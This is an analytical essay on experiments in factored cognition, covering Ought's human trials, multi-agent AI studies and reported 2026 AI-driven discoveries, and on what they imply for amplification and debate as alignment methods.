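Even 95 per cent accuracy would leave 150,000 mistakes in three million decisions, and a single wrong merge can corrupt every circuit the neuron belongs to. Li and colleagues note that people still check both the traced neurons and the detected synapses. The models in their test also answered only set questions about one spot in the brain at a time, so they could have scored 100 per cent on FlyWire's images without anyone learning that the images showed the brain reversed.

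## Ought's experiments with strictly divided reasoning

Between 2018 and 2020, Ought ran experiments that restricted contributors' view of the wider problem, either by giving each person very little time or by limiting how much each could read. FlyWire's proofreaders, by contrast, knew they were mapping a fly's brain, and members of most other large collaborations could look at the wider problem whenever they liked. Ought's experiments come closer than any of these larger projects to testing factored cognition.

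### Ten minutes each

In Relay, which ran from September to November 2018, people wrote computer programs in ten-minute turns. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need both mathematics and code. One puzzle is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. For 5 there are six ways, from 4 + 1 to 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1, but for 100 there are more than 190 million, so a solver has to find a rule for counting them.

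The first player saw only the problem, and had a shared document for notes and a window for code. After ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of the work took over both. The relay ended when the Project Euler website accepted a player's answer, so nobody had to judge anyone else's reasoning to know whether the group had succeeded.

The volunteers were 103 programmers. They started 40 problems, 25 of which had chains of more than five people, and solved four in 48 hours of combined work. The organisers thought one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, and at that rate one person could solve at least 32 in the same time. This comparison is unfair to Relay, though, because the players spread their hours over all 40 problems, at an average of 72 minutes each, and left most of them unfinished.

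The longest chain, of 41 people, worked for nearly seven hours on a problem about pandigital step numbers. In a step number, each digit differs from the next by 1, as in 45,656. A pandigital number contains every digit from 0 to 9. The players' code used ten yes-or-no flags to record which digits a number contained. One line wrongly set the flag for the first digit to "no", and the error was still there when the last player finished. This mistake makes the program reject 9,876,543,210, because its only 9 comes first. That is the only ten-digit number that qualifies, so a test on ten-digit numbers would have returned 0 instead of 1.

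An experienced programmer might well have tried that, but someone with ten minutes had to understand the problem and other people's code before they could think of it. Correcting the line would have taken seconds, but the job wasn't self-contained, because finding the line required a good idea of what the whole program was supposed to do.

The notes caused trouble too. One player remembers opening a ten-page document that recorded everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the whole turn. On a problem about prime numbers, by contrast, it was clear that the group needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. A programmer could write that routine in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem, but someone who did understand it had to see that the routine was needed.

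Some chains went well. Three players quickly built on each other's work to solve the problem Prize Strings. Seven made real progress on Empty Chairs without finishing it. After 13 attempts at A Scoop of Blancmange, the players' answer was off by one in the eighth decimal place. Players also invented conventions, such as crossing out notes that later players could ignore, and some gave up their turns to tidy the document.

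Ought (2018) found that people needed several turns to learn to leave their work in good order for the next player instead of getting as far as they could themselves. At the time of that report, 98 people had signed up and made 281 attempts, or fewer than three each on average, and a few keen players had done much of the work. Some participants could not have solved the problems even alone, and players could not tell whether a stranger had put a bug in the code.

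The organisers therefore concluded only that Relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person working normally, as they had not run a rigorous comparison. Ben Goldhaber, who led the experiment, later said that the experiment settled little about factored cognition, since the difficulties could have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

### Trees that would not finish

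Relay's players could see the whole problem, though they had no time to absorb it. Ought's Mosaic software divided questions into a tree, and each person saw only one small part. In late 2018, Ought held seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten people each, mostly on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. In most sessions, people had about 90 seconds for each piece of work. The groups finished only a few questions, because those that one person could answer in five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours.

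Ought concluded that the 90-second limit made people frantic, and favoured limiting the text instead, for example to 400 characters of input and 400 of output. It was confident that the same people could learn to answer SAT questions reliably with more practice and time. It also suspected that its work on these questions had not yet reached the hardest part of factored cognition.

Tasks with a known procedure were much easier to divide than understanding a page of prose, for which nobody had a comparable procedure. Derek Elkins, a programmer at Ought, answered questions about how to evaluate two small expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. The software could then reuse his answers to evaluate any other expression in the language.

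Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a change of approach in March of that year. Instead of dividing up the work of answering a question, participants now divided up the work of judging which of two answers was better. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a sudoku, and people or AI systems that can already give good answers don't have to rebuild them from small steps. Ought had also found that dividing up the work of answering took extremely large trees for any question complex enough to be interesting.

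In the new game, a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to decide what a music critic thought of an album. The judge could put up to six questions to two experts who had read the whole review, one honest and the other trying to mislead. Each question went to another judge, who again had to choose between two answers. These trees of questions grew too, and one reached 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments, shared among 22 people. After more than two months, its main question was still unanswered.

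Ought had expected players to find good ways of dividing questions as they tried to win. Players did develop some interesting tactics, but many suited only this game and its music reviews. Ought came to think that finding good decompositions required a few people to spend concentrated time on the problem, preferably with some background in probability and logic. So this work did not divide well among people who took part only occasionally.

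In one strategy, proposed by Paul Christiano and William Saunders, the judge always asks the experts what procedure to use for choosing between the two answers, and then carries it out. This delegates the choice of approach too, as defenders of HCH suggest. Ought considered this strategy and three others promising, but none seemed sufficient on its own.

### One step of an argument

Ought then ran a simpler experiment with film reviews by Roger Ebert. An Ought employee acting as the expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built the best argument for the claim, even if it was false, and a second expert chose quotations to undermine each step.

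At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw short quotations for and against it. At depth 2, an argument tree had about four steps on average, and each judge saw one step at a time. Some judges saw quotations and decided whether they supported a subclaim, while others decided whether the main claim would follow if all the subclaims were true. Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 of them with true claims, and collected 2,722 judgements.

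The judgements became a verdict as follows:

1. At least four people say how likely they think a step's claim is to be true, given the evidence. Suppose they answer 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent.
2. Take a chosen percentile of their answers. The 25th percentile here is 17.5 per cent.
3. Pass the step if this figure is above a chosen threshold.
4. Accept the main claim only if every step passes.

The last rule treats an argument as only as strong as its weakest step. It rejects a false claim if the judges spot even one bad step, but it also rejects a true claim if they mistakenly reject one sound step. If judges accept each sound step 90 per cent of the time, independently of the other steps, a sound four-step argument passes only 66 per cent of the time. For a sound thousand-step argument to pass 90 per cent of the time, they could wrongly reject only about one sound step in 9,500.

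Ought cared most about precision, the share of accepted claims that are true. Recall is the share of true claims that the judges accept, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right.

| Depth | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (claim only) | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 (claim and quotations) | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 (claim, subclaims and quotations) | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

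The perfect precision at depth 0 means little, because the judges accepted only two claims. At depth 2 they accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, and rejected the other 14 true claims. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of about 0.51.

These figures are also the most favourable, because Ought chose the percentile and threshold for each depth after seeing the judgements. It picked the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 0.8. For depth 2 these were the 1st percentile and 23 per cent, so one very doubtful judge could get an argument rejected. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent, accuracy at depth 2 fell to 0.59 and precision to 0.60. With the median and a threshold of 75 per cent, accuracy was 0.55. Few settings gave both high precision and high accuracy, and with only 49 trees, a few settings will look good by luck. A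 fair test would apply the chosen settings to new trees.

The divided judgements probably still contained a real signal. People who saw only the claim guessed correctly whether it was true for about 20 of 51 claims, so prior knowledge doesn't explain the signal. The divided judgements also identified some bad steps. When steps were scored by the 25th percentile of the answers, nine of the false claims had a step rated below 25 per cent, compared with one of the true claims.

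The experiment gives much weaker evidence that deeper trees work better, which amplification depends on. The gap in accuracy between depths 1 and 2 is about two claims. Judges who combined subclaims at depth 2 could also read up to 600 characters, compared with 400 for every judge at depth 1, though some of the extra characters were standard wording. Ought did not conclude that the two depths differed.

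### High-school activists

One false claim, slightly simplified, was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The quotations supporting it described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film as being about "slumming brats". A judge who saw only these could reasonably think the activists were teenagers. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, which a reader of the whole review could tell from scattered remarks, including one that a member of the group had finished college.

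The second expert could rebut the claim only with short quotations from a review that might run to 5,000 characters. Suppose the words "kids" and "brats" make the claim 60 per cent likely, and the rest of the review contains four independent hints, each halving the odds. One hint lowers the probability to 43 per cent, which leaves a judge unsure. All four lower it to about 9 per cent. In this invented example, a full reading can settle a question that no single quotation would.

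A claim about a different review failed for another reason. The claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but not that the reviewer was glad about the political statement in particular. The reviewer actually welcomed the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges overlooked the gap in the argument, and the second expert could not point it out because no quotation from the review mentions it.

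The experiments ran into the same limits with true claims. A critic can make a film sound good by describing its scenes for a paragraph without praising it, so no single sentence shows that the review is positive. Ought hoped that larger trees could handle such cases, and that letting people rebut an argument in their own words would help with missing evidence. Both seem likely to help, but people can only ask about a hint elsewhere in the review if they already suspect it is there.

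The employees who wrote the claims also built the arguments for them. They knew what the experiment was for and chose claims that suited small trees. Some participants judged more than one step of the same tree, although Ought excluded judgements from people who said this had influenced them. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step, which suggests many were unsure what the task required.

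Evans (2020) announced the results to other alignment researchers in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, later asked in a comment whether these were Ought's last experiments on factored cognition, since the results did not seem very conclusive to him. Ought went on to build Elicit, an AI research assistant that divides up tasks such as reviewing scientific papers.

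### Wentworth and the lawyer

In 2022 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in a deliberately one-sided essay that the outcome of Relay had been obvious in advance, because working life already shows that people divide intellectual problems badly. He expects that a business owner who knows what a contract is for, working with a lawyer who knows contract law, will usually write a worse contract than a business owner who is also an expert in the law. Designers who can't program have the same difficulty working with engineers. Companies would pay a great deal for a general solution, but none exists. Wentworth thinks this is because it is hard to divide a problem into parts that people can work on mostly independently.

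Wentworth had heard from a participant that Relay players spent their turns catching up and repeating each other's work until one person, usually the same one, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in five minutes. Wentworth thought this basically matched the published account, but the two differ. Wentworth was unsure of the five-minute figure, and turns actually lasted ten minutes. The players of Prize Strings and Empty Chairs did build on each other's work. Wentworth also took the result as a plain failure to divide problems, whereas the organisers thought inexperience might explain much of it.

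The story of the lone solver resembles a prediction that Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made before anyone had played. Shah thought that on a 45-minute problem the fifth player might ignore the first four, work out the answer, and leave later players to write the code. For a harder problem, about cubes whose digits can be rearranged to make other cubes, Shah guessed that a relay would need more than 250 hours, at least 50 times as long as one person would need.

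Shah and Wei Dai still thought that Wentworth relied too heavily on human organisations. Wei Dai pointed out that economists' explanations of why firms are inefficient depend on people wanting different things, which copies of one person would not. Firms also have to pay their coordinators, while HCH can add more without paying them. Shah added that copies need to work out a good procedure only once, whereas a company has to teach it to every employee. He suspected that Relay's players would have done much better if they had agreed on a procedure in advance.

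Wentworth accepted the point about procedures, but thought that anyone relying on it should make testing it on people a high priority. The two sides remained further apart on shared goals. Wentworth argued that much of the difficulty lies in finding out what matters to other parts of the organisation, however well everyone gets on. Another participant described a shared house early in the Covid pandemic, where the housemates spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. They then agreed that people could do as they liked if they estimated their risk of infection and paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance. The housemates already trusted each other to be honest. The price helped because each person could see, in one number, how much the risk from an outing mattered to the others.

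Wei Dai replied that HCH has unlimited free labour to work such things out. That labour helps only if the result fits into a message that someone can read and use in fifteen minutes. The meaning of "kids" in a film review may not fit into such a message, though a price does.

### Mistakes that travel upwards

Wentworth worried that even in a tree of well-meaning copies, somebody near the bottom might drop the question and send up a convincing but mistaken warning instead. Each level has room for only a few messages, so people pass on the ones they find hardest to leave out. In a tree of 1.5 trillion people, if one in a million wrote such a warning, there would be about 1.5 million of them. The few that reached the top could be extremely persuasive, even if nobody had tried to deceive.

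A strict rule that people may return only an answer to the question they received would stop many of these messages, but it would also have stopped Hanny van Arkel from asking about the green blob beside her galaxy. The rule would not stop persuasive wrong answers to the right question, which Ought's judges often accepted. Ought found that they tended to believe what they read, with average ratings mostly above 50 per cent even for false claims. Asking several judges and acting on the most doubtful one counters this, but in Ought's trees it also meant rejecting more than half of the true claims.

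When someone objected that companies achieve things no individual could, Wentworth answered that companies put in far more hours, whereas factored cognition needs a group to succeed without any member doing a large part of the thinking. Even if many problems divide well, one sub-problem that nobody can divide may keep the whole problem from being solved, as Antihydra does with the sixth busy beaver number.

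### How much a small tree can show

*Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition* (Harth, 2020) introduces a series that approaches the question through mathematics and how thinking works. The series leans against the view that HCH would be superintelligent, because good ways to divide a problem are hard to find without long experience of it.

In a discussion of the series, Shah agreed that amplification could still work even if nobody ever demonstrated that a group of people, each with limited time, could solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they had not read. Shah does not expect a small number of people to manage this without extra tricks, and doubts that Ought expected it either. Ought had talked from early on about making trees larger by automating some steps and reusing old answers. According to Shah, Ought chose tasks where success would help build a case for safety, not tasks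 where failure would show that factored cognition can't work.

This is a fair defence. Relay's longest chain took less than seven hours of work, whereas even a five-level tree takes 341 hours. If small trees would fail whether or not large ones work, their failure is only weak evidence against large ones. But the same reasoning makes the claim hard to test with people, since nobody can run a tree with billions of them.

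Testing whether results improve as a tree grows would be more informative. If accuracy on new claims kept rising from depth 1 to depth 5, with settings fixed in advance, that would be some reason to expect higher accuracy at depth 20. The trees in Ought's published experiment stopped at depth 2. Ought hoped that a tree of depth 5 would reliably judge a wider range of claims, and that people could eventually use such trees to check claims about whole collections of books.

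## Teams of AI agents

Nobody could recruit enough people to test whether much deeper trees than Ought's would work better. With AI agents, the main obstacle is money. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, deciding what to do next and using tools such as web search. An experimenter can compare a team of identical agents with one agent working alone, giving each side the same total amount of computing. The records of Polymath and Foldit contain no comparison of this kind.

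### A million moves without a mistake

When a task is divided into many steps, a single mistake can spoil the result. If each of n steps is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the whole chain is correct with probability p^n. At 99 per cent per step, that is 37 per cent for 100 steps and about 0.004 per cent for 1,000. To have a 90 per cent chance of completing a million steps without error, an agent could average only about one mistake per ten million steps.

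Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, got round this by holding a vote on every step. Their system, MAKER, keeps putting the same small question to fresh copies of a model until one answer is k votes ahead of any other. In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. The right answer then wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

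If p is 99 per cent and the winner needs a lead of three votes, the wrong answer wins about once in 970,000 steps, and a million-step chain succeeds 36 per cent of the time. With a lead of four votes, the wrong answer wins about once in 96 million steps, and the chain succeeds 99 per cent of the time. Each vote added to the required lead makes mistakes 99 times rarer, so a much longer chain needs only a slightly larger lead.

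Meyerson and colleagues tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg in between. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never go on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that attempted the whole puzzle in one go had failed beyond five or six disks. MAKER used GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model that got about one move in a thousand wrong. With a required lead of three votes, MAKER completed all the moves without an error.

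Voting works much better on single moves than on long stretches. A copy that gets each move right 99 per cent of the time would write out 1,000 moves without an error about once in 23,000 tries, and the vote would need several such successes. By the paper's formulas, solving the whole puzzle this way would cost more than 10,000 times as much as voting on each move.

The formulas also assume that the copies make their mistakes independently, which was not quite true of Galaxy Zoo's volunteers. MAKER discarded answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, since both were signs that a copy's reasoning had gone wrong. This removed many cases where two copies failed on the same move. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason.

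Every prompt contained the strategy for solving the puzzle, so the agents didn't have to work it out. The researchers had also decided in advance that each step would be one move. They did this to test whether models can carry out a plan separately from whether they can think of one. The handover was also unusually easy. An agent needed only the previous move and the positions of 20 disks, which fit in a few lines, whereas one player in Ought's Relay inherited ten pages of notes.

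MAKER is also less of a team than it sounds. Each move depends on the position left by the last, so only the votes on a single move could happen at the same time. One copy of the model could have played every part, like the person with the notebook, provided it forgot everything else between votes. This forgetting was deliberate, because models become less reliable as their own earlier output accumulates in their context. Relay's players, by contrast, would have done better if they could have remembered more.

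Meyerson and colleagues have also let agents choose the steps, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers, though people worked out a procedure for long multiplication centuries ago. The researchers leave open whether some important problems can't be broken into such steps, or whether the right steps are too hard to find.

### One agent or several, on the same budget

For most work, nobody knows the right steps in advance. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams on six sets of more realistic tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It kept the prompts, tools and total amount of reasoning the same, and changed only how the agents worked together. In the arrangement most like HCH, a coordinator splits up the task, hands the parts to other agents and combines their results.

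| Task | One agent (% success) | Team with a coordinator (% success) | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 63 | +81% |
| Searching the web | 32 | 32 | 0% |
| Office tasks | 63 | 62 | −1% |
| Fixing software | 52 | 51 | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34 | 28 | −19% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57 | 28 | −50% |

The financial questions were easy to divide among agents. One could read the news, another a company's filings, and a third could look at its operations, and the coordinator could combine their findings at the end. A single agent worked through the same sources in turn and didn't get far into any of them.

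In the Minecraft tasks, an agent had to make objects from a stock of materials, and each action changed what it could do next. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the blocks in place and crafted the wall. In a team, one agent researched the recipe, which took no time, and another checked an inventory that everyone could already see. Only the third agent did anything useful, and the agents' messages used up reasoning the team needed for the task.

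Among the other arrangements, agents that debated as equals did 9 per cent better than the single agent at searching the web, while agents that worked separately, with nobody comparing their answers, did 70 per cent worse than the single agent at planning. Averaged over all the tasks and arrangements, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than one agent, but the results varied so widely that this average is not very informative.

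Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. If this rule of thumb holds generally, it favours amplification, which is meant for questions that one model can't yet answer. But on the command-line tasks, a single agent's success rate was well below that threshold, and the coordinated team still succeeded about a fifth less often. The statistical term behind the rule also failed the paper's stricter tests, and two of the six task sets had only 20 tasks for each combination of model and arrangement. Whether a task can be divided seems a better guide to whether extra agents will help than how hard it is.

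The paper also reports that separate agents "amplify" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents with a coordinator, but these figures are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times, though teams whose members checked each other's work were still better at containing errors.

One side experiment bears directly on oversight, since amplification puts a weaker judge above stronger helpers. On the web-search tasks, a weak model coordinating strong helpers did better than a strong model coordinating weak helpers, for all three companies' models. With Anthropic's models, the weak coordinator with strong helpers also beat an all-strong team, by 42 per cent to 32, but the mixed teams from OpenAI and Google did worse than their all-strong teams. The researchers could check the answers, so if a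 weak coordinator had combined the findings badly, the scores would have shown it.

The teams in these experiments shared very small budgets, averaging about 4,800 tokens of reasoning per trial (a token is a short piece of text, typically a bit less than a word). According to the paper's fitted curve, a team of four agents takes about 2.75 times as many turns as a team of two. On a fixed budget, more turns leave less reasoning for each one, and Kim and colleagues conclude that agents have too little left once a team grows beyond three or four. This inefficiency matters less for amplification, because an inefficient team can still provide answers worth training on.

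More recent work on larger teams also finds that coordination overhead becomes large. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents built web applications together, and token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. Adding more agents raised both the total and the average. The team size that uses the fewest tokens per agent may not be the one that builds the best application.

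### Ten thousand agents and a vortex

In September 2026, a team of about 10,000 agents solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize, though the results above gave little reason to expect that such a large team would succeed. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. The agents proved that it can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit within a finite time. Their example is a vortex that spirals inwards, becoming longer and thinner as it speeds up, while a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

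OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the work went:

1. On 1 September, staff heard rumours that two Millennium problems had fallen, and set agents running a new internal model to work on all the open ones. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can blow up.
2. Nearly 100 agents worked on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. After about 50 hours, they had proved that these can blow up even with no outside force.
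3. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result.
4. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the most useful insights from each, and put these into new prompts.
5. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 found the proof. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put it into Lean and check it.

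At the top level, people divided the work by giving groups rival versions of the problem rather than pieces of it. OpenAI doesn't explain how the 10,000 agents in the successful group divided the work among themselves, which is the information we would most need to test factored cognition.

Agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. That is some 48,000 tokens per message, so an agent wrote, on average, about as much as a short novel between one message and the next. Divided equally among 10,000 agents, the total comes to 13 million tokens each, about 2,700 times what an entire team had for a trial in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Agents could also run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They were much more like O'Donnell, who thought for hours before posting a short comment, than like a worker in a tree with fifteen minutes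 and one narrow question.

### Layers of fluid

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces the most important idea to Luis Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral dissertation and his later work with his adviser, Diego Córdoba. While most of the field relied on computer simulations, they built solutions by hand from an infinite series of layers. Each layer is well behaved, but together they form a "cascade" that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations. Their outside force was too rough for the prize problem, so the remaining task was to build a similar cascade with a smooth force.

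Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's agents relied heavily on this work. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Earlier work had narrowed the problem to a clearer one, as with the reduction that Polymath5 left on its website. The remaining step was still extremely hard, but the agents did not have to invent the approach.

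The Euler result may be better evidence of originality. According to Scientific American, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were working on a related version of the problem. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, said the agents had solved the Euler problem by totally different means from theirs, but acknowledged that the Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs.

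Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* presents both sides of a dispute over that similarity. Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge had a proof of blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force by 15 August, and that almost nobody else was taking this approach. He had been putting drafts into Codex. When he learned that OpenAI's proof also used a force, he saw "a bright red flag". He says he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on his sessions and got no answer. He also says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used his data and isn't accusing anyone.

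OpenAI replies that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair released it. The company thinks it unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. It accepts that the pair came first on the Euler equations with a force. If the drafts did influence the model, some of what looks like the agents' contribution came from two people outside the team. Even if they didn't, OpenAI had a strong hint from the rumour that problems of this kind had become solvable. A lone mathematician seldom gets such a hint when choosing what to work on.

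The official problem allows a smooth outside force, though Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* describes OpenAI's proof as eligible for the prize only through a controversial loophole. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup with no outside force, as Terence Tao reported that month. The two mathematicians, using AI, went further than OpenAI's 10,000 agents, though they had the advantage of coming second.

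### Team, model or repeated attempts?

OpenAI's result has three obvious explanations, which can all be partly true. The agents may have achieved more by working together, the new model may have been strong enough to find the proof without much help, or 10,000 attempts may have been enough for one to succeed by luck.

With so many agents, luck alone could produce a proof. If each of 10,000 agents worked separately and had a one in 10,000 chance of finding the proof, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one would succeed. If each had a one in 2,000 chance, that would rise to over 99 per cent. Because Lean can pick out a correct proof from any number of wrong ones, the agents would not have to agree on which was best. But OpenAI's staff passed the Euler result and other insights between groups, and the group that succeeded had received such prompts, so its agents were not making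 separate attempts from scratch.

The model's strength is just as hard to determine. OpenAI calls it "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, but The Rundown AI points out that no controlled comparison shows by how much. OpenAI also switched its agents to a further-trained version partway through.

A proper test would compare the original effort with three others that each use the same 130 billion tokens: 10,000 agents that never communicate, 100 agents that each have 100 times as long, and 10,000 copies of an older model. It would be expensive. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the original effort cost "millions of dollars", and OpenAI told reporters that a customer would have paid about $15 million. The test would also need a different problem, because agents with internet access could now look up the proof, just as Gowers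 and Tao can't attempt the density Hales–Jewett theorem again without already knowing how to prove it.

OpenAI's next large release suggests that the model matters more than the team. In October 2026, according to Retraction Watch, the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of them, without anyone splitting up the problems or carrying insights from one group to another.

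However, a single prompt is only the human contribution, and it can start a great deal of computing, including many attempts or a whole team of agents. The success rate also depends on which problems OpenAI chose, and a typical problem on a list of 4,000 is unlikely to be as hard as Navier–Stokes.

The more than 3,600 problems the model failed to solve may be more useful here than the ones it solved. OpenAI could give a random half of them to teams of agents and the other half to single agents with the same total budget. If the teams solved many more than the single agents, and more than the same number of agents working separately, that would be good evidence that working together helps on research problems.

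### A strange stretch of DNA

Some searches are much easier to divide among agents than a proof is. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial antiviral defence that biologists have adapted to edit genes. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) describes the find as an unusual pattern of DNA in the genetic code of viruses. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does.

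Together, the agents worked for about 20,000 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work for one person. Different agents can search different parts of a database without waiting for each other, so a large team can search more than one agent could alone. But searching more doesn't necessarily help a team recognise which patterns are worth pursuing. For example, other Galaxy Zoo volunteers had looked at the green blob before van Arkel asked what it was.

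Here, too, other people may have had the idea first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told reporters that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team. The team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't read them. Mestre doesn't allege deliberate copying. He thinks it likelier that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

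If Mestre is right that the findings match, a small group of biologists was able to conceive of this finding without 950 agents. The agents may still have reached it independently, and much faster. To judge how much of the discovery was the agents' own, outsiders would need to see what the biologists asked them to do at each stage, how many other odd patterns they reported, and who decided to examine this one further.

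## What the stalls mean for amplification and debate

Amplification assumes that people can find a useful way to split a problem before they understand it, that each piece makes sense with little context, that somebody catches mistakes before they spread, and that small steps can add up to new concepts.

The assumption about splitting has the least support in the human record. The prime-gaps group took its split from Zhang's finished proof, and occasional participants in Ought's experiments did not find good splits. The assumption about context has little more support, since contributors to the density Hales–Jewett project needed the big picture to make even a small contribution. Computers reliably caught mistakes in the busy beaver proof, where every piece had an exact statement, but Ought's judges often accepted false steps that sounded right. New concepts such as Maynard's sieve and Gilmer's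 use of entropy came from individuals who had spent months or years away from the problem. Small steps did not lead to these ideas in these projects, though they might have.

### Splits written in advance

Christiano and colleagues wrote the splits for their five puzzles by hand. One puzzle is to find the length of the shortest route between two points on a map with 64 points and 128 one-way links. The program gets the first step of the route from X, the model in training, then gets X's estimate of the remaining distance and adds one. To improve the first step, the program compares X's suggestion with a second candidate, sometimes just a random neighbour. It uses X to estimate how far each is from the destination and keeps the closer one. X's first answers are guesses, but the program can check directly whether two points are linked. X therefore learns the shortest distances early, and these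 help it choose better first steps on longer routes.

Without distillation, this procedure would be inefficient. Evidently, a clumsy split can still be good enough for training, so the assumption about splitting is easier to satisfy than Polymath's history suggests. But whoever wrote the program already knew how to find shortest routes. The trainers must also choose practice questions in advance that cover the sub-questions that come up along the way. For shortest routes, the sub-questions are more questions about routes. For the union-closed sets conjecture, practice questions chosen in 2016 would have had to include one about the entropy of a union, which nobody had thought to ask about.

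### Asking for her hand

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI tried a messier task. They trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels far too long for the model to read at once. An algorithm cut each book into chunks, and the model summarised each chunk, then summarised groups of those summaries until only one was left. If each pass shortens the text by a factor of seven, three passes reduce 100,000 words to about 290. People trained the model by writing summaries and by choosing the better of two that the model had written. They judged each summary only against the text the model had just worked from, so they didn't have to read the book.

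For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent for GPT-3 to have seen, and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5 per cent of its summaries and a 5 for more than 15 per cent. On average its summaries were much worse than people's, and they often read like lists of events. The project shows that people can usefully supervise work on a book they haven't read. But anyone who reads the book can judge the summary, so the model and its helpers went beyond a single supervisor only in the amount of work they did.

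In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that the request is for a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A summary can also go wrong without any misunderstanding. If two characters' growing resentment shows in one small detail per chapter, every chapter summary can reasonably leave it out, and the book summary then misses one of its main themes.

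Mistakes also built up. Raters scored summaries of whole books lower than the model's work on any of the separate tasks. Training on every level of the tree did no better than training on its first branch. Wu and colleagues think that a model could learn better ways to split a book, but that this might not solve all these problems.

More recent training methods use AI critics to help with judging, without building a deep tree. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a weaker model scores a stronger model's answers, with or without a critic's argument, and the scores are used as a training signal. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) note that large-scale training for mathematics has used one model to criticise a proof and another to criticise the criticism. Neither method shows whether many small steps can add up to a new concept.

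### Ramanujan and the numbered houses

Srinivasa Ramanujan, a largely self-taught Indian mathematician, filled notebooks with thousands of results and hardly any proofs. Alignment researchers have discussed whether HCH, the tree of ordinary thinkers, could understand and match an AI theorem-prover that worked as Ramanujan seemed to, by insight, without visible steps.

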